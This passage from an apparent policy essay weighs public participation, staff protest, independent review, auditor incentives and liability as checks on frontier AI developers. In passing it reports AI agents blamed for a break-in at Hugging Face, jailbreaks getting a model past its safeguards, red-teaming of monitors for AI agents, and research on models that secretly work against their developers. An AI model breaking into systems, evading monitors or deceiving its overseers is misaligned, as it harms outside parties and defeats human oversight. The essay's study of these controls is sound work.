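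Participants may also know about harms that experts miss. Arkansas introduced an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people would get, and officials defended it as more objective than human assessors. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of recipients had their hours cut substantially. A panel that included people who depended on this care might have raised the problem before the cuts began.

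Experience of this kind is less useful for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But technical facts alone don't settle a safety decision. Suppose experts agree that releasing a model now carries a 1% chance of a serious accident, and that six more months of testing would halve that chance but delay a useful medical tool. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how people weigh the benefits against the danger, and engineers have no special claim to decide that for everyone else.

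Advocates also argue that groups can reason better than individuals. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 when this is true. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is 40%, the majority will be wrong just as often. An assembly therefore needs briefings that leave its members right more often than not. Even then, members who all read the same briefing don't judge independently, so a mistake in it could mislead most of them. Under Frazier's plan, experts in government and industry would compile the training material, which would give developers considerable influence over the council.

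The public may not want to take these decisions away from experts. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, favours more public input, but cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry to handle AI guardrails.

### The case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich questioned whether participation is worthwhile in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) summarises his argument and replies to it. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It would be justified if AI coerced people, affected their lives pervasively or drew them into new systems of cooperation, but Himmelreich argues that AI does none of these things by itself. For instance, a court that uses an algorithm was already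 coercive, and the deeper effects come from the society around the technology. He does not oppose democratic control of AI and favours a deliberative approach, but denies that more participation is always better.

Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work, and that developers' choices, such as how to define a "fair" system, carry values into society. They agree with Himmelreich that much of the debate is superficial. Participants can rarely refuse a system altogether, so Maas and Moreno Inglés think participation needs legal backing and perhaps different ownership of AI companies.

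Himmelreich's argument is more convincing for a tool that sorts job applications than for a model that could cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe could harm anyone, including people who never deal with an institution that uses AI, so its effects would be pervasive. This shows that the public should have some control, but not that a citizens' assembly should exercise it when a legislature could pass a law. Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies know more about their models and can act sooner than governments, that governments are not always democratic, and that AI crosses borders. These are good reasons to add assemblies to legislation, but weaker reasons to do without legislation, since a company that sets up an assembly voluntarily can usually close it.

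Farrell objects that a randomly chosen group has no real relationship with the public it stands for. He draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who compared assemblies that mirror a population to maps, which give information about a country but have no authority to act for it. An assembly lacks that authority because the public hasn't chosen its members and they don't report back to the public. By the time other people hear of a recommendation they dislike, the group has probably dissolved. The company gains some legitimacy without anyone gaining the power to hold it to account. Farrell thinks many of the organisers are sincere, and that engineers like choosing people at random partly because it resembles the sampling problems they already know how to solve.

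The criticism applies to every experiment at level 1. It is weaker against a binding assembly, because jurors are also strangers who go home after the trial, and courts still carry out their verdicts. But courts have appeals and published procedures. An assembly on AI would need something similar, or its members would be no more accountable to the public than the company is.

A more practical difficulty is that involving the public is slow. Anthropic's extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet took almost a week in February 2025, while Frazier's council would need three months of training before it did anything. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a way around this. One assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and another could review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. For a developer, this would mean deciding beforehand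 which test results should stop a release. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* even counts some delay as a benefit, because it leaves time to consider safety.

Advance planning works only if people can foresee the decision and have time to prepare. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that if we had a few years, the right course would be to hold deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly. She concedes that there may not be that much time.

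### Objecting without an invitation

People can protest, sue, talk to journalists or sign petitions without waiting for a company to consult them. These are forms of what Hirschman called voice, and they give the company less control over the agenda because its critics choose the subject.

Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who built, used or regulated an AI system. Some of the demands got results quickly. British students forced the government to drop an algorithm that had set their A-level grades in 2020, and staff protests ended Google's part in Project Maven, a US military contract. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the lawsuits against it had ended.

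Those under pressure usually resisted. They denied responsibility or harm, claimed that the law gave critics no right to challenge them, praised the system's benefits, withheld evidence, or made small concessions and delayed the rest. People in Idaho who challenged cuts to their disability benefits faced several of these tactics. The state called its formula a trade secret, so they argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to object. In 2017 they won a settlement that required Idaho to replace the formula, but the state had not fully introduced a new one by 2026.

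Pi and colleagues chose cases for variety and relied on public records, so the study can't show how often pressure succeeds, but it does suggest when. Four cases that ended within a year, including the A-level dispute, all involved an immediate harm, an obvious culprit and an easy alternative. Protests tended to fail when the harm still lay in the future and the demand threatened something the institution valued highly. Google's staff could not repeat their earlier success when they protested against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, partly because the contract's terms prevented the company from withdrawing.

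Demands to slow down frontier AI have both disadvantages. The 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause training more powerful models attracted enormous publicity, but Pi and colleagues class its outcome as minimal or unresolved. A campaign might do better to ask first for something narrower, such as access to test results, and then use what it learns to support a larger demand.

### When the staff object

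In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter of their own. More than 1,300 have called on the US government to back an international slowdown, according to Landemore and Tang. Their employers can't easily call them ignorant or replace them all, so their objections threaten the companies in a way that most petitions don't. But they were asking the government to act, so each company could easily carry on as before. Amodei called for a slower pace two months later, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the letter influenced him.

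Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says public and staff pressure on AI companies has a "pretty remarkable" record given the modest effort behind it. He thinks this is because many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and their leaders fear that staff will leave if they come to see the company as a villain. OpenAI's president had already withdrawn a $25 million political gift after employees objected, which fits his account.

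His own recent example is less impressive. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law that would have made it hard for the government to halt the training of a dangerous model, and would have overridden many state laws on AI safety. Critics attacked it fiercely, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states. But the critics won only some lesser points, since by Wiblin's account the company was offering to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them halt training themselves. Wiblin is also arguing for more people to take up this work, and a fair test of its record would count the campaigns that companies ignored.

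Staff who object take a personal risk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him he was being fired over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its secrets.

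OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. But colleagues may keep quiet even if they only suspect that the researchers are right. The three said in an open letter that they feared this was already happening, Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports.

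Leaving in protest also weakens the critics who stay at the company. Hirschman warned that an organisation can lose its most effective voices when the members who care most leave first. This may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, said that of about 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI, only around 16 remained by that summer, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of the safety teams, said safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He and another senior researcher, John Schulman, then joined Anthropic, which kept their expertise in the industry but meant they could no longer object from inside OpenAI.

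Employees don't always press for caution either. They often own shares in the company, and Transformer reports that Kokotajlo gave up his to be free to criticise OpenAI. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board that was supposed to be the check on him.

Cohen and Suzor list three things people need to challenge a company effectively: the ability to organise, a separation of powers within the system that governs the company, and independent sources of information. The 1,300 employees showed that they could organise. But in the dispute over the three researchers, OpenAI was employer, investigator and judge, and it held most of the evidence.

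## What would independent review add?

If an independent reviewer could examine the evidence in such a dispute, outsiders would not have to take either side's word. In an independent review, a body that the developer does not control examines its models or practices. Reviewers can see a model before release, know how to test it, and can produce a finding that others can act on.

A single competent review would give a customer much better evidence of whether a developer is careful than years of using its product. In an earlier example, a customer who thought a developer was 50% likely to be careful could raise that estimate only to about 51% after five years without a disaster. Suppose instead that a reviewer passes 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones. Starting from the same 50%, she should raise her estimate to 82% if the developer passes and lower it to 11% if it fails.

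People who never buy the product, such as insurers and legislators, can also use a reviewer's findings. The prospect of a bad review may also deter carelessness. In the earlier example of a developer tempted to skimp on safety, a 10% chance of discovery was enough to make skimping pointless. A reviewer who caught and published one lapse in five would be enough to deter the developer, provided that customers left in response.

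### Four powers a reviewer may hold

A reviewer may have up to four powers over a developer. Access is the right to gather information. It may be limited to sending questions to a finished model, or it may extend to examining the model's training and internal workings and interviewing the people who built it. Publication is the right to tell outsiders what the review found. Delay is the right to make the developer wait, for example until tests are complete. A veto is the right to forbid a training run, a use of the model or a release.

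A reviewer who has access but can't publish can still help a developer that wants to be careful. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with similar results. A company can fix such faults without telling the public, but if it would rather not fix them, a reviewer who can't publish has no way to press it.

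Publishing a review's findings comes too late to prevent irreversible harm if the developer has already gone ahead. In 2024 the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, under voluntary agreements. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they tested its biological, cyber and software skills, and that jailbreaks got it to give answers its safeguards should have blocked. The institutes published their results about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic may have learned of the problems sooner, but the public had no chance to object before the release.

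A power to delay would have solved that problem, but it also lets a slow or overcautious reviewer hold up a useful product. A veto goes further because it replaces the developer's judgement with the reviewer's. The most obvious body to hold a veto is a government.

### What METR has found

METR does more of this work than most reviewers, and its access has grown. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) then reviewed the analysis of AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the analysis did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that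 AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

Six months later METR had evidence that this was happening. From 12 August to 29 October it examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number.

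Customers could not have learned this by using Claude. Anthropic had itself published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that people who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise continued at its old rate. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

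Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said revealing what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That danger is real, since rivals read these reports too. But a company could use the same argument to hide evidence that is merely embarrassing, and the public couldn't tell the difference. A government body bound to secrecy could read the full version and say whether the cuts were fair.

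METR also could not make Anthropic act. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic announced 25 days after the report that it had delayed training its next model, but nobody has shown that METR's findings were the reason.

METR is easier to trust than most reviewers because its money comes from donors, not developers. Donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR does accept access to models and free use of them, according to its *Featured Research*, so it still depends on the goodwill of the companies it reviews. A developer could punish an unwelcome finding by inviting another reviewer next time. Anthropic instead gave METR more access after the criticism in May. I find that encouraging, but it is a single case, and Anthropic had good reason to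 look open because it was about to sell shares to the public.

Giving reviewers more access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its digital keys to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A reviewer that held the details of an unreleased model would be a much more attractive target.

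### The embedded evaluators so far

Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic compares the independent evaluators working inside the company to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic itself calls the comparison imperfect. One important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners.

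Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the evaluators seem to have won concessions by negotiating.

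Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own requirements, as Clubic lists them, include financial independence, which Accenture doesn't appear to have, and the freedom to publish, which SecureBio doesn't yet have.

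OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz describes the terms in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
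- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot tell the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it can also stop Apollo from publishing things that staff know and the documents leave out, which is the information that makes staff most useful to a reviewer.

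Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners. But he concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise, because the evaluators can't read its internal messages, can speak only to certain people, and have not been asked to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they had to negotiate, since Altman had already promised access like an employee's. Balesni is in dispute with the company, but the published terms support him on this point.

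OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, but the Accord is easy to fulfil. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It is voluntary and doesn't specify who pays the reviewer, what the reviewer sees or who receives the reviewer's reports. An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 can require companies to give auditors access they could otherwise refuse, but an auditor can delay or forbid a release only if the law separately grants that power.

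The table shows the first two powers. As the parties have described them, none of these arrangements gives the reviewer the power to delay or veto.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes, 2024 | The model before release | Yes, but the results came out after release |
| METR's review of Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, unreleased results and staff interviews | Yes, after heavy redaction |
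| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Like an employee's, with a few exceptions | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only with approval |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | Selected material for a limited period | Varies, with redactions and other limits |
| White House Accord | Left to the company and its auditor | Left to the company and its auditor |

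It is too early to judge what the embedded evaluators have achieved. In late November Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had begun working with them. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report from its embedded team, and McCandlish said the review of Anthropic's acceleration was a separate project that began earlier. OpenAI's evaluators had barely started by the end of November.

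### When the reviewed party picks and pays

A reviewer that competes for a developer's business has the same incentive as any other company to please its customer. Two studies from outside AI show how much damage this can do and how to limit it.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. The state requires the test, but private garages carry it out. Drivers choose the garage and pay for the test. Because the state restricts the price, garages can't attract many customers by charging less, but they can by being lenient. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while most of the harm from its exhaust falls on other people.

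Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which helps explain the higher pass rates. New garages seem to have used leniency to break into the market. Garage locations were not random, so places with many garages could differ in other ways. But the finding about lost customers fits well with the explanation that competition encourages leniency, because a driver can leave an honest garage only if there is another one to go to.

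Customers learn little from a certificate if the reviewer is lenient. If the reviewer in the example at the start of this section passed 80% of careless developers instead of 20%, a pass would raise the customer's estimate from 50% to only 53%.

The other study is an experiment, so it gives stronger evidence about causes. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required certain industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

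The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half of them kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

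Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Truthful reports mattered in Gujarat partly because the regulator could act on them, and could even close a plant.

Because the researchers changed everything together, the experiment can't show which measure did most of the work. A simple calculation suggests why they might need one another. A reviewer has a financial reason to be honest if

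chance of a re-check × penalty for a false report > profit from keeping the client.

Suppose a client brings the reviewer $2 million a year in profit and would stay for five years, for a total of $10 million. If the regulator re-checks one report in five and always catches the false ones among those, the penalty must be more than $50 million to deter false reports. If the regulator instead assigns the reviewer and pays it the same whatever it finds, the reviewer loses no business by being honest, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

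Reviewers also have reputations, and a certificate from one known to be lenient might convince nobody. Whether reputation protects the public depends on who uses the certificate. The New York driver wanted only a pass, so a garage's reputation for leniency was good for business. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents would want an accurate review, and competition for the insurer's business could make reviewers stricter. But insurers may not be able to cover catastrophic accidents, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, so they would have less reason to insist on an accurate review of those risks.

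### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that private regulators compete for developers' business under public supervision. Gillian Hadfield is a law and economics scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would encourage regulators to invent better and cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

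Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, develop the idea further in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. They argue that companies understand the technology, but only a government can legitimately decide how much risk the public should accept. The government would therefore set outcomes on matters such as biological risk, child safety and AI that copies itself without permission, and licensed "independent verification organisations" would design and run the tests for them. A developer could not verify its own systems, and these private organisations could update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

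Hadfield and Freedman cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as evidence that such partnerships last. FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of the SEC. It is good evidence that a private body can regulate under public authority. But FINRA has no real competitor, so brokers can't switch to a more lenient regulator, and its example doesn't show that regulators stay strict when they have to compete for clients.

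Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private certifiers, which would write safety standards and audit developers against them. A certified developer would be protected from certain lawsuits when other people misused its models. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or deceived its certifier, and a certifier that ignored violations could lose its licence. The legal protection would give developers a strong reason to join, and legislatures would not have to write technical rules for a technology that changes every few months.

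Both designs let the developer choose its reviewer, as New York lets drivers choose a garage. The legal protection Ball proposes could make the problem worse, because the more a pass is worth, the more a developer gains by finding a reviewer who will grant it.

The main defence in both designs is that a lenient reviewer could lose its licence. In the example above, that would cost the reviewer $10 million per client. With a one-in-five chance of a re-check, the threat would outweigh the gain from a false report only if the reviewer had more than five such clients. It would easily deter a firm that audited thousands of ordinary businesses. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a specialist reviewer might have one or two clients and little to lose by pleasing them. The threat is even weaker if nobody re-checks the reports, because the government would then probably learn of leniency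 only after an accident.

Governments could keep private reviewers and still adopt parts of Gujarat's approach. Developers would pay into a central fund, the licensing body would assign reviewers, and a separate team would repeat some of the tests. Reviewers would then compete for licences rather than for developers' approval.

This would be harder to do for AI than for factories. Few organisations have the expertise, so a lottery might have only three or four to choose from. Moving reviewers between rivals would also spread each company's secrets. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR's team because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Long assignments would reduce the number of people who learn each company's secrets, but they would also give reviewers more time to become friendly with the company.

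Measurement is the bigger obstacle. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney and measure its smoke again. A second team can repeat an AI test if the developer has kept the exact version of the model. But one claim Apollo is assessing is that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Two honest teams could look at the same records and disagree about that, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a reviewer had been lenient.

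### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began as an ambitious version of this idea. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. A later California State Assembly analysis describes a new state commission that would have published two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for safety.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which has no commission and no second set of standards. An existing state agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will designate independent verification organisations. It must also bring together working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No developer has to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess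 Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

The table compares the final law with the other arrangements.

| | Who licenses the reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | The state | The driver | The driver | A car's emissions |
| Gujarat, old system | The state | The plant | The plant | The plant's pollution |
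| Gujarat, experiment | The state | A lottery | A central fund | The plant's pollution, with re-checks |
| Hadfield and Clark | The government | The developer | The developer | Results set by the government |
| Ball | A government body | The developer | The developer, presumably | The certifier's safety standards |
| California's SB 813 | A state agency | The developer, if it wants a review | The developer may pay | Risks, using methods the reviewer proposes |

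SB 813 addresses conflicts of interest. A reviewer may charge the developer market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the reviewer must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. These rules would stop a developer from openly buying a pass. But New York's garages were lenient even without bribes because they wanted drivers to come back the next year, and a California reviewer will want the same of developers. The law contains neither of the strongest safeguards from Gujarat, random assignment and repeated measurements. The agency must have a procedure for suspending reviewers that misrepresent their findings, but the law doesn't specify how the agency would discover them.

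California also declined to offer the legal protection that Ball recommends. If someone sues there over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an Ohio bill described by Hadfield and Freedman, a developer that submitted to verification would be legally presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have to disprove it. Without that presumption, California's developers have less reason to seek a review, but also less reason to look for a lenient reviewer.

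One useful provision lets a verification organisation remove trade secrets or dangerous information from its yearly report to the state, but requires it to describe what it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. This report covers the organisation's methods and funding, not its findings about each developer. A similar rule for those findings would have helped readers of METR's November report.

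A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises it. The state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell certain AI audits. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register. Auditors may not punish employees for specified kinds of whistleblowing. They may not take on an audit if they have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. If that rule applied to embedded evaluators, Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would be hard to defend.

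The legislature removed one of the bill's stronger protections before passing it. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor can apply to the frontier developer as soon as she has signed the report.

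## What would binding rules and liability add?

Although a developer may refuse a reviewer it dislikes, it can't lawfully opt out of a legal duty. If the duty also binds its rivals, being careful no longer puts the developer at a disadvantage.

In an earlier example, two developers each earn 10 points if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and its rival earns 12. Without a law, both choose to be careless. Suppose a law fines any careless developer 3 points. A careless developer then earns 9 against a careful rival, which is less than the 10 it would earn by being careful. Against a careless rival, it earns −1, which is less than the 0 it would earn by being careful. Both developers therefore choose to be careful, neither pays the fine, and each earns 10 points instead of 2.

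The law has to bind both developers. If it binds only one, that developer takes care and earns 0 while its rival earns 12. Officials also have to catch offenders. Any fine above 2 points is enough if they always do, but if they catch only one careless developer in ten, the fine has to be above 20 points, twice what a developer earns when both take care.

### Preventing harm or paying for it

Liability leaves the precautions to the developer and makes it pay for the harm afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell compared this with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought that differences in knowledge about the risk and in running costs generally favour liability, while the chance that the injurer couldn't pay for all the harm or wouldn't be sued favours regulation.

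Liability lets companies choose their own precautions and makes them pay if they choose badly, which makes sense because they usually know their products better than officials do. Frontier developers have this advantage. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and complains that it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent. But developers know less about catastrophic risks than about everyday faults, and a government may know more than they do about who is trying to build biological weapons. If a developer is liable only when it was careless, a court also needs outside expertise to decide what a careful developer would have done.

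Developers' limited ability to pay is a much bigger problem. In the earlier example, a $1 billion safeguard cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by half a percentage point. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would save an average of $5 billion a year by installing it. But if the developer could pay at most $130 billion, roughly what Anthropic holds in cash and short-term investments, the safeguard would save it only $650 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer would not install it. The developer would need at least $200 billion to lose for the safeguard to be worth buying, or $400 billion if victims had only an even chance of winning in court.

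Victims may also struggle to show who harmed them. An attacker might have used several companies' models, and each company could blame the others. The Hugging Face break-in was easier to attribute because OpenAI itself announced that its agents were responsible. When harm is spread thinly over millions of people, none of them has much reason to sue, and after the worst accidents there might be no working courts.

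Where accidents are rare, courts cost less to run than inspections, because courts hear cases only after someone is hurt, while inspectors draw salaries every year. The saving matters a great deal when there are thousands of small businesses to inspect, but there are only a few frontier AI developers. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the European Union expanded its AI Office by 38 people to begin monitoring AI companies. Even at $1 million a year each, they would pay for themselves by cutting the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by one in 20,000. This estimate excludes the developers' own compliance costs.

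For catastrophic accidents, the case for regulation is stronger than the case for liability on everything except knowledge, where it is mixed. Shavell thought a combination of the two was usually best. Amodei also wants both, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit just because it had complied with AI legislation.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil tries to fix liability's main weakness by proposing that courts award extra damages for small accidents that could have been enormous. Suppose a careless practice has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller, $10 million accident. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. If a court added $10 billion to the damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the developer would pay that $1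 billion on average, before any disaster and while it still had the money.

That award would be a thousand times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the damage, so legislatures would probably have to authorise such awards. Courts would also face the knowledge problem, because they would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened.

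### The laws in force

A law can require a developer to disclose what it does, follow certain steps, or keep risk below a set level. Only a limit on risk requires a safety result, and none of the main laws on frontier models as of December 2026 sets such a limit.

The EU's AI Act comes closest. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The steps in Article 55 include testing models, assessing and reducing these risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. The article sets no limit on the remaining risk. Since 2 August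 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and fine companies.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law's heaviest duties fall on companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and carry out a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new model before releasing it. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers decisions about internal use that customers never see. But each developer writes its own framework, so a company can comply by setting modest standards and meeting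 them.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have had to qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations.

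| Law | In force | Main demand on frontier developers | Maximum fine | Can officials take a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | A process for assessing and reducing large risks | 3% of yearly sales, or €15 million if higher | Yes, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Disclosure, and carrying out the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | Not under this law |
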